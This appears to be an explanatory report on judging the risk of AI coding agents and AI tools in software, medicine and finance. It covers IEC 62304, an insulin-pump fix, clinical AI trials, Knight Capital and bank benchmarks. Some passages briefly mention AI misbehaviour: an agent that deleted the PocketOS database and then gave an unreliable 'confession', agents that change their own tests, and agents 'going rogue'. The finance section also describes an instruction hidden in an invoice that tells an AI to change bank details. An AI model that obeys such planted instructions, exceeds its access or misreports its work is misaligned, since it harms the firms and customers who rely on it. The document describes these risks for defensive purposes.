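*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to consider whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed the affected system is, and how an attack would affect the business. The technical severity score isn't enough on its own, because the same flaw can be harmless in an isolated test system and disastrous in one that holds customer records.

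### The same code in different uses

These cases support the idea that risk belongs to the use of software more than to programming as such. Suppose a team uses the same date calculation in three programs, and in each it is wrong by one day:

| Use | Harm | When someone notices | Can the team undo it? | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weekly chart for the team | Brief confusion | At the next meeting | Yes, by making a new chart | The team |
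| Customer invoices | Payments in the wrong month | When a customer complains | Mostly, by reissuing them | Customers and accountants |
| Automatic deletion of expired records | Records disappear too early | When someone needs one | Only from a backup | The people who need the records |

The three cases need different amounts of checking, even though the code and the chance of a mistake are the same. A glance is enough for the chart. The invoices should have a test for each office and a staged release. For the deletions, someone who knows the rules should also check the dates, and the team should practise restoring a deleted record.

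The way developers work also matters. The PocketOS agent was working on a routine task, and the danger came from the token it could reach. A harmless program can therefore be risky to write if the agent has access to something valuable. A mistake in software can also spread to millions of machines within minutes, while mistakes in most other kinds of work can't spread that way.

A team can often limit the damage from a failure with less effort than it would take to add checks. If the program hid expired records for 30 days before deleting them for good, people would have time to notice a wrong date and get their records back. The team could then check changes to the deletion code about as carefully as changes to the invoices.

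## Judging the risk in medicine

A coding agent that helps write the software in an insulin pump never deals with a patient, and the manufacturer can test its work for weeks before anyone depends on it. An AI tool that suggests a diagnosis may affect a patient within minutes. Good results in one use are weak evidence about the other, so a hospital or manufacturer should judge them separately.

### The rules for medical software

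Manufacturers of medical devices generally follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining device software. They classify the software by the worst harm a failure could do, and the class determines how rigorous development must be, according to MathWorks' *IEC 62304*.

| Class | Worst harm from a failure | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Plan the work, write down the requirements, test the whole system against them, and keep records of versions, changes and reported problems |
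| B | An injury that isn't serious | All of this, plus document the architecture, test the parts separately and together, and trace each hazard to a safeguard and a test of that safeguard |
| C | Death or serious injury | All of this, plus document a detailed design for each unit of code and apply stricter criteria for accepting it |

When choosing the class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, so it can't justify a lower class by arguing that its developers or coding agent rarely make mistakes. A safeguard outside the software, such as a separate circuit that limits the dose, can lower the class.

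The 2015 version of the standard is still current. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, reported in July 2026 that the second edition may not appear until 2029. The draft replaces the three classes with two levels, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025).

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats every software change to a medical device, even a small bug fix, as a design change that the manufacturer must review, approve and document. Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), many changes require nothing more. But if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer needs a new clearance, called a 510(k), before it can sell the changed device. Updates that only improve security usually don't need one. Devices that went through the stricter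 premarket approval process have separate rules.

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess the makers of all but the lowest-risk devices. A manufacturer must tell its notified body about substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. For the highest-risk class, which includes pumps that set the dose automatically from a glucose sensor, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance.

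Neither IEC 62304 nor the FDA's 510(k) guidance has separate requirements for code written by AI. Under the August 2025 guidance described in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025), the FDA lets some manufacturers agree on future changes with the agency in advance, but only for devices that contain AI. An ordinary pump wouldn't qualify just because an AI agent wrote some of its code.

There is also little research on agents in this kind of work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows a woman without formal training in software engineering who used an agent to build a healthcare platform that is now in use. The platform isn't a medical device, but the study explains why a manufacturer can't treat an agent like a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. An agent guesses what unclear requests mean and may change its own tests, so the manufacturer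 has to check each piece of work rather than approve the tool once.

### One change to an insulin pump

Suppose a person with diabetes takes 6 units of insulin at noon. Their pump is programmed to treat a dose as wearing off evenly over four hours, so at one o'clock it counts 4.5 units as still working. Correcting their high blood sugar would take 5 units. The pump should subtract the 4.5 and suggest half a unit.

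But the person has just flown east and moved the pump's clock forward by three hours. The pump uses the clock to work out the age of the last dose, so it treats the noon dose as four hours old and suggests all 5 units. The extra insulin could make the person unconscious or kill them.

The repair may take only ten lines of code, to replace the clock with a timer that counts the hours since the last dose. Because a wrong dose can kill, the dosing software is in class C unless something outside it limits the harm. The manufacturer goes through these steps:

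1. It records the problem, reproduces it and finds out which pumps are affected. It also decides whether to warn users or recall pumps in the meantime.
2. Engineers and clinicians look for new risks in the repair. The timer might stop if the battery dies, so they add a safeguard. After a loss of power, the pump won't suggest a dose until the person confirms when they took the last one.
3. The team updates the requirements and the detailed design, and then the code.
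4. It tests the timer by itself, with the rest of the software and on real pumps. Someone other than the author of the code works out the correct doses.
5. It links the hazard to the requirement, the code and the test results, so that an inspector can follow the whole chain.
6. It decides whether it needs a regulator's permission.

In the United States, the last step depends partly on what the FDA originally cleared. If the specification already called for a timer, the repair only makes the pump meet its specification, so a new 510(k) is most likely unnecessary, according to a summary of the FDA's draft guidance by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. If the specification called for the clock, the repair changes the design to reduce a known risk, which probably requires a new 510(k). The battery safeguard would probably require one in either case, because it is a new way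 of controlling a risk.

These invented figures show where an agent might save time:

| Work | Hours by hand | Hours with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing and investigating the fault | 20 | 10 |
| Analysing the risks | 30 | 25 |
| Updating requirements and design | 20 | 12 |
| Writing the code | 6 | 2 |
| Writing and running automated tests | 40 | 20 |
| Independent review and tests on real pumps | 80 | 75 |
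| Linking and completing the records | 40 | 20 |
| Deciding on and preparing the submission | 60 | 45 |
| Total | 296 | 209 |

The agent saves 29% of the hours, but only four of the 87 hours saved come from writing code. Paperwork is a realistic use, and *Vibe Medicine* (2026) describes agents that help sort software into safety classes and draft regulatory documents. Someone still has to check that the test named in a record covers the hazard, because a missing link between the two is easy to spot but a plausible wrong one can pass an inspection.

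At $150 an hour, the agent saves about $13,000. If it raised the chance of a dangerous dosing error reaching patients by 0.1 percentage points, and such an error cost more than $13 million, the expected loss would exceed the savings. An error that killed several people could easily cost that much. The manufacturer would do better to use the agent for tests and records, where people can check its work, and spend some of the saved hours on independent testing.

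### AI that writes the notes

AI scribes have some of the best trial evidence among lower-risk clinical tools. A scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, which the clinician then corrects. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. Nabla cut doctors' note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group, while Microsoft's DAX made no clear difference. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving per assisted visit may have been larger. They reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

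In a 24-week trial with 66 clinicians, ambient AI scribes saved about 22 minutes a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Exhaustion and detachment from work also fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale.

Clinicians may overestimate the time AI saves them, as developers did in METR's first trial. In the pilot in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians said they saved hours each week on work outside clinic hours, but the records showed that even frequent users spent an average of just 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes. A review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence that scribes save time as low-certainty. A clinic that buys a scribe should therefore expect a modest time saving and perhaps less tired staff,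 but probably not many extra appointments.

### AI that checks a clinician's decisions

The largest body of evidence from everyday care comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship, treat most of its patients. A tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes as they type. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice they may ignore, and red for serious concerns, which they must read before continuing.

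*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When Penda, which runs the clinics, called patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI staff carried out most of the study, which wasn't a randomised trial.

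Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, later randomly assigned 103 Penda clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The crude and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, including one with 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other.

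Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group's notes, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. The tool clearly improved the notes, but its effect on patients was too small or uncertain for a trial of this size to detect. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that it harmed anyone.

A study in Nigeria helps explain the gap between notes and outcomes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading an AI's comments. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who had only the written records preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had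 examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

The AI's advice didn't clearly improve health workers' use of laboratory tests either. They ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

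Part of the problem was that the AI had only the health worker's notes. Symptoms the worker hadn't asked about were unavailable to both the AI and anyone who reviewed the notes later. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap.

A stronger model may not solve it either, because a clinician working with an AI doesn't necessarily do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials on written cases. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with it didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

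### Trusting bad advice and losing practice

Doctors can miss errors in AI advice even after training in how to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. No comparison group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. A real tool would also hopefully be wrong less than half the time.

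The harm depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether a sample had enough tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they corrected a wrong answer 29 times and changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more common.

A trial of a more accurate tool had a better result because the tool gave pathologists much less wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists replaced a correct answer with the AI's error in 12 of those 120.

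Clinicians might also get worse at working without AI. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in examinations without AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so differences between the patients or some other change may explain the fall.

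*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a published reply to the study, argued that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the work when a tool takes over one part. It recommended measuring performance with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with it turned off. The Polish researchers answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They added that if AI does weaken doctors' unaided skill, trials that compare the same doctors with and without it may exaggerate its benefit.

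A larger Norwegian study then found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
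|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, these doctors' results without AI were about the same as before, so they hadn't learned anything lasting from the tool.

The two studies may not contradict each other. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports that AI mostly helps doctors find very small growths, which the Norwegian measure left out. A loss of skill in finding them could therefore show up in the Polish figures but not the Norwegian ones. For now, the evidence doesn't establish that AI makes clinicians lose skill, but a hospital can check its own staff at little cost.

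### Why clinical errors are harder to catch

A developer can run thousands of tests on a change before anyone uses it, but a clinician can't first try a treatment on a copy of the patient. Exams and written cases test some of an AI's knowledge, but they supply the relevant facts, which a real patient may forget to mention.

Patient outcomes also take time to appear and depend on more than the quality of care. Most patients in primary care recover even after a wrong diagnosis, and some get worse after a correct one. Suppose an AI tool lowers treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, about the improvement that Agweyu and colleagues' adjusted estimate implies. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. A clinic that sees 60 patients a day would take about a year to see enough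 patients for both groups, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

Clinicians can't undo a dose of the wrong drug, or a delay of months while a cancer grew, the way a software team can revert faulty code. Patients bear most of this harm, and they often can't tell whether the clinician or the AI made the mistake.

Clinicians are also personally responsible in a way that few employed developers are. In many countries, a patient can sue for negligence, and the court asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. Following an AI's suggestion isn't a defence by itself. A clinician who rejects good advice may also have to explain why, particularly if the system recorded a red alert. The clinician could lose their licence, while the software company can often limit its liability by contract.

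This gives clinicians a strong reason to check advice, but the experiments suggest that they don't always succeed. US law nevertheless relies on their checks. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that some decision-support software falls outside device regulation. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A hospital that buys such a tool can't assume that the FDA has tested it, so it should ask the seller for trial results in similar patients.

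### The risks of care without AI

Care without AI also often goes wrong. Earlier research cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* found that doctors miss up to a quarter of growths in the bowel. In the Penda trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of the alerts, and the experts thought the clinicians' decision whether to follow the advice was justified in just 28%. Ignoring good advice may have been a bigger problem in this trial than trusting bad advice.

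Waiting for better evidence can also harm patients. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in richer countries. For many patients, the alternative to a clinical officer with AI is a clinical officer without it, or nobody. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient in the trial and didn't noticeably lengthen visits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a child whom a Penda clinician would have sent home if the tool hadn't raised a concern. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. One case can't show that the tool helps on average, but it shows how going without it could harm a patient.

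The risk also differs greatly between uses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 ranks AI tools by how strongly they direct a decision or whether they act on their own, and by how much harm they would cause if wrong. By that standard, drafting a note or booking a routine check-up carries much less risk than choosing a drug.

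Even these tasks can become dangerous if nobody checks the result. If a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, the next clinician may prescribe penicillin, and an AI that checks the prescription against the notes won't catch the error. If a scheduling tool treats an urgent referral as routine, it may delay a cancer diagnosis by weeks. Clinicians could read the allergies and medicines back to the patient before signing the note, and a person could confirm every referral that the tool classes as routine.

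## Judging the risk in finance

A bank can use a coding agent to change the program that sends its orders to a stock exchange, or it can use an AI model to read a company's accounts and suggest what to buy. The program may repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, but a person can usually read the suggestion before acting on it. A firm should judge the two uses separately, as in medicine.

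### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, long before coding agents, a software fault at the US broker Knight Capital ran for about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated and traced the fault back nine years in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

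Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A feature of this program, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was complete.

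In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders.

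Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Staged release and rollback usually protect online software, but neither helped Knight. It had released the code in stages from 27 July, but the orders that used the flag didn't begin until 1 August, so the early stages didn't expose the problem. During the crisis, staff rolled back the new code on the seven working servers, which made things worse because the flag then turned on Power Peg there too.

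Knight also had a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

The SEC concluded that a second person checking the servers could have prevented the failure. But the most expensive gap was that nothing stopped the program once it went wrong. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Staff had to monitor the positions on a screen that didn't show the limits.

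Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. If trading had stopped automatically when those positions reached $2 million, the same percentage loss would have been about $140,000. Under the break-even rule, a limit like this can do more to make delegation worthwhile than a large improvement in the code.

A coding agent could easily make the same mistake. It might reuse the flag because the old feature looked unused, and its tests would pass because they ran on a machine that had the new code. The agent could discover the eighth server only if someone gave it access to a list of the software running on each server.

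### Rules on trading, software changes and models

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its 2010 market access rule. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The broker must also document its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. These duties are the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

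In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. They must test, approve and record changes to their systems, report major incidents to regulators, and manage the risks of relying on technology suppliers. The detailed rules also require firms to plan how to abort or recover from a failed change, and the people who approve a change must be independent of those who develop it. An agent that merges its own changes would therefore be hard to reconcile with the law. A hosted coding agent is probably also a technology service under the act, in which case the firm must manage the risks of relying on the agent's supplier.

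Model risk is the danger of making bad decisions because of a faulty or misused model. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve replaced its 2011 guidance on this risk, SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. Two other US bank regulators issued the same guidance, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the earlier version for national banks. Advice to follow SR 11-7 is therefore out of date.

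The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends testing a model before use, having independent experts challenge it and comparing its results with what later happens. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or broken laws. It also covers less than its name might suggest:

| What the bank uses | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
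|---|---|
| A statistical model that predicts whether borrowers will repay | Yes, even if an agent wrote its code |
| A program that adds interest by a fixed rule | No, because it has no statistical or economic theory behind it |
| A coding agent | No, because generative and agentic AI are outside its scope |
| A chatbot that answers customers with a language model | No, for the same reason |

The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance leaves out. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

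### What banks report about coding agents

Large US banks now give investors figures on productivity gains from AI, as The Next Web's *Wall Street’s six largest banks cut 15,000 jobs* describes. The figures for software vary widely:

- Wells Fargo's chief executive said generative AI had made its engineers 30–35% more efficient at writing code, with no cut in their number so far, according to Particle News.
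- Goldman Sachs saw efficiency gains of up to 20% among its developers, its chief information officer told American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper*.
- Citigroup's incoming finance chief reported a 9% productivity improvement in software development, according to AI News.

Wells Fargo and Citigroup may have had similar gains. If writing code takes a third of a developer's week and becomes 32% faster, the developer can finish about 9% more work overall. But executives reported these numbers without a comparison group or an error rate, so they are much weaker evidence than the company studies of pull requests.

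Citigroup's chief executive has also said that automated code reviews save 100,000 developer hours a week, according to *From JPMorgan to Citi, here's how the biggest banks on Wall Street*. That equals the working time of 2,500 people at 40 hours each, but the saving is real only if the automated reviews catch as many problems as the human work they replace.

Developers at the bank BNY disagreed about how useful AI coding tools were, according to 2,989 survey responses collected for *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and Williams, 2026). The researchers also interviewed 11 of the developers and, based on those interviews, recommended measuring long-term effects as well as immediate output. At Goldman Sachs, Marco Argenti tracks how fast the bank's 12,000 engineers get from an idea to working software, according to *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,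 2026).

Banks also differ on who may use coding agents. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that Goldman encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, then restricted the tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, citing productivity and risk management. BNY lets staff build applications on an internal platform it controls. The Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds each responsible for the code they commit.

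Goldman's restriction makes sense for any program that can send an order or a payment, because a trader may know whether the program gives the right price but not what happens when a server restarts. The restriction makes less sense for a chart that only the trader will see.

### What accountants gained

The best-known study of AI in everyday financial work is by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, the software sorts transactions into categories, summarises contracts and flags unusual entries.

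Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. They finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and used 12% more categories in their records, which makes the accounts more detailed. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) adds that extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, a reduction of about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

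The software alone probably doesn't explain the 55%. Three and a half hours is enough time for about a tenth more work, so the rest must have another source. AI may have sped up other tasks too, or busier accountants may have been more eager to adopt it. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) also reports that AI users had no significant increase in the number of different clients, so some of the extra support may have gone to existing clients.

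In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the registration of their research, Choi and Xie note that the firms in their data chose to use AI, and they planned an experiment with random assignment to address this weakness. In a pilot, accountants given AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. The pilot makes it more credible that the gain is real, but it can't confirm how large the gain is in everyday work.

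Faster, more detailed accounts aren't necessarily more correct. Choi and Xie found that accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions even for uncertain transactions. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior staff stepped in more often when the software reported low confidence, while junior staff were more likely to accept its answer. A firm could require a second person to review every low-confidence entry above a certain amount.

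### How well AI does the work alone

Recent benchmarks test AI agents on whole pieces of financial work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) sets its tasks in ten invented companies at the end of a month. Agents have to reconcile accounts, post transactions and explain differences from the budget, using about seven files per task. Accountants wrote the tasks and the grading criteria.

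*DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) contains 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27 hours on average. The training company Handshake AI built a simulated bank with email, chat and shared files. Agents had to search more than 1,300 emails, build a financial model and send it to the right person, sometimes after a late correction to the numbers (Toulon, *Frontier AI models are struggling*). The scores come from 商傳媒's *頂尖 AI 實測投行初階工作 合格率僅一成難以替代人力* (2026).

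For questions about public companies' filings, there is Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, which had results from June 2026.

| Benchmark | Best score with partial credit | Best score for fully correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings (Vals AI) | 58% | About 46% |
| Monthly accounting (Benchek and colleagues) | 56% | 21.5% in at least one of eight attempts; 2.6% in all eight |
| Junior bankers' tasks (Handshake AI) | About 70% | About 11% |
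| Deal analysis (Sonwalkar) | 58% | Not reported |

The models are improving quickly. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, Claude Fable 5.2 led a slightly revised version of the filings test with 69% on 19 November. The accounting results are from July and don't include the newest models.

Partial credit makes the models look more useful than they would be without supervision, because a valuation that is 70% right may still give the wrong price. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding eight times in a row also matters, because a company closes its accounts every month and needs a correct result each time.

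As models improve, some kinds of mistakes seem to be declining faster than others. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) examined spreadsheets that agents had built. Among the strongest agents, misreading the task or poor professional judgement caused 85% of the faulty attempts, while errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused only 13%. Some agents built spreadsheets that paid employees a full month's salary twice a month. Sonwalkar similarly found that models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs.

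Investment results need even more caution. JPMorgan tested AI agents that move money between investments as markets change. In historical simulations, eight of them beat the bank's own rules-based model and a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). But a language model may have learned from its training data how markets moved during the simulated period. A fair test would use only dates after the model's training ended and would deduct the cost of every trade from the returns.

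### Which mistakes a firm can undo

Whether a firm can correct a financial error depends mainly on how far the error has spread. An accountant who finds a payment in the wrong category before the books close can move it. After the company publishes its accounts, it may have to correct them publicly, and investors may already have bought shares based on the wrong figures.

A firm usually can't cancel an executed trade just because it was a mistake. It can make the opposite trade, but at the current price, which is how Knight's unwanted positions turned into a loss. A bank that sends a payment to the wrong account can ask for the money back, but the recipient may have spent it, or may be a criminal who moved it within minutes.

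A bank can reverse an unlawful refusal of credit and pay compensation, but by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy. Some applicants may never discover that the refusal was unlawful. Poor investment advice can go unnoticed for years because even good advice sometimes loses money.

An AI tool is therefore much safer if a person must approve the actions it prepares. It could draft ledger entries freely, but a payment to a new account would wait until a person had confirmed the details through a separate channel. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) recommends human review, access controls, records of where each figure came from, reconciliation and a way to roll back entries, even for models that pass its test.

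Some banks already limit what agents can do alone. *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026) reported in September that Bank of America had given an AI assistant to more than 18,000 customer service staff, which helped shorten calls by nearly a minute on average. The bank's technology chief has been more conservative about systems that act on their own, and feels that incidents of agents going rogue have justified this caution.

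### When many firms use the same model

Suppose 30 funds hold the same company's bonds and use the same model to analyze its accounts. The model misclassifies a one-off cost as a yearly one, and all 30 funds decide to sell on the same morning. One fund could have sold at close to the usual price, but 30 selling at once will push the price down. The lower price may force other investors to sell too, even if their own analysis was right.

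Knight's trading shows that one firm can move prices. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Other traders got better or worse prices than they should have because of a fault they knew nothing about.

Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. Benchek and colleagues found that the three best models, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had very similar failure profiles, with faulty reasoning causing 59–79% of each model's failures. *Crypto Accounting Bench* found the same pattern of errors in every model family. This doesn't prove that the models give the same wrong answer to the same question, which is what would make 30 funds sell together. But a firm shouldn't assume that a second model's errors are independent of the first's.

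The Federal Reserve's current guidance, which doesn't cover generative AI, recommends looking at risks from models that share data, assumptions or methods. A bank can do this for its own models, but it can't see which ones its competitors use. Only a regulator could collect that information. Until one does, a bank can at least test what would happen to its positions if many others sold at once.

### Compared with medicine and ordinary software

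Finance has some advantages over medicine. Nearly all the relevant facts are already in digital records, whereas a clinician's AI may be missing a symptom that nobody asked the patient about. Money can also compensate for most financial losses, though not for all their consequences.

Firms can also check many results by reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same transactions, such as the company's ledger and its bank statement. A missing payment shows up as a difference between the two, often within a day, while doctors have no comparable way to find out that a diagnosis was wrong.

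Reconciliation catches only errors that make the records disagree. If an AI tool records a new delivery van as a repair, the ledger will still match the bank statement, but the company's profit will be wrong. In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, the best attempts got the quantity of the asset right every time and the amount right in 97.8% of cases. Yet even with three attempts, no model produced fully correct entries for more than 57% of the tasks. Most of the remaining errors were wrong accounts or missing lines, so a firm that relies on matching totals would miss many of them.

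Finance is harder than ordinary software partly because losses grow so fast. Knight's software fault cost about $10 million a minute. A developer can't find the cause and write a fix that quickly, so an automatic limit has to stop the trading first.

AI systems in finance also face deliberate attacks. Reuters' *As Wall Street banks finance and adopt AI, risks mount* (2026) describes new security threats to banks that adopt AI. For example, if an AI processes invoices, a criminal could hide an instruction in one to change the supplier's bank details. A tool that handles honest invoices accurately may still follow that instruction, so a firm has to test it with hostile invoices and keep it from changing bank details by itself.

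Finally, financial firms often have to explain a decision long after making it. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the main reasons or how to obtain them, and an auditor may ask why an entry is in a particular account. A language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards, but like the "confession" of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, it may not give the real reason. The firm therefore needs to save records when it makes the decision, including the documents the model used, the model's version, its answer and the name of the person who approved it. For a small ledger entry, keeping and checking these records could take longer than entering the transaction by hand.

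## Judging whether the gains will carry over to another industry

Someone who runs a law firm or a call centre can't simply borrow the percentages from programming. Demirer and colleagues warn that their own estimates may not extrapolate beyond software. It is more useful to ask what makes a programming task suit an AI, and whether the task in question is similar. Five questions cover most of this:

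- Is the work digital?
- Can someone check the result cheaply and quickly?
- Can people undo an error?
- Has anyone written down the necessary knowledge?
- May the person using the AI act on its output?

The questions about digital work and written knowledge mostly concern whether an AI can do the task, while the other three concern how safely and quickly people can use the result.

### What studies of other office work found

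The best-known evidence from outside software is about customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a company that introduced an AI assistant to its support staff in stages. The current version of the paper covers 5,172 workers, who resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

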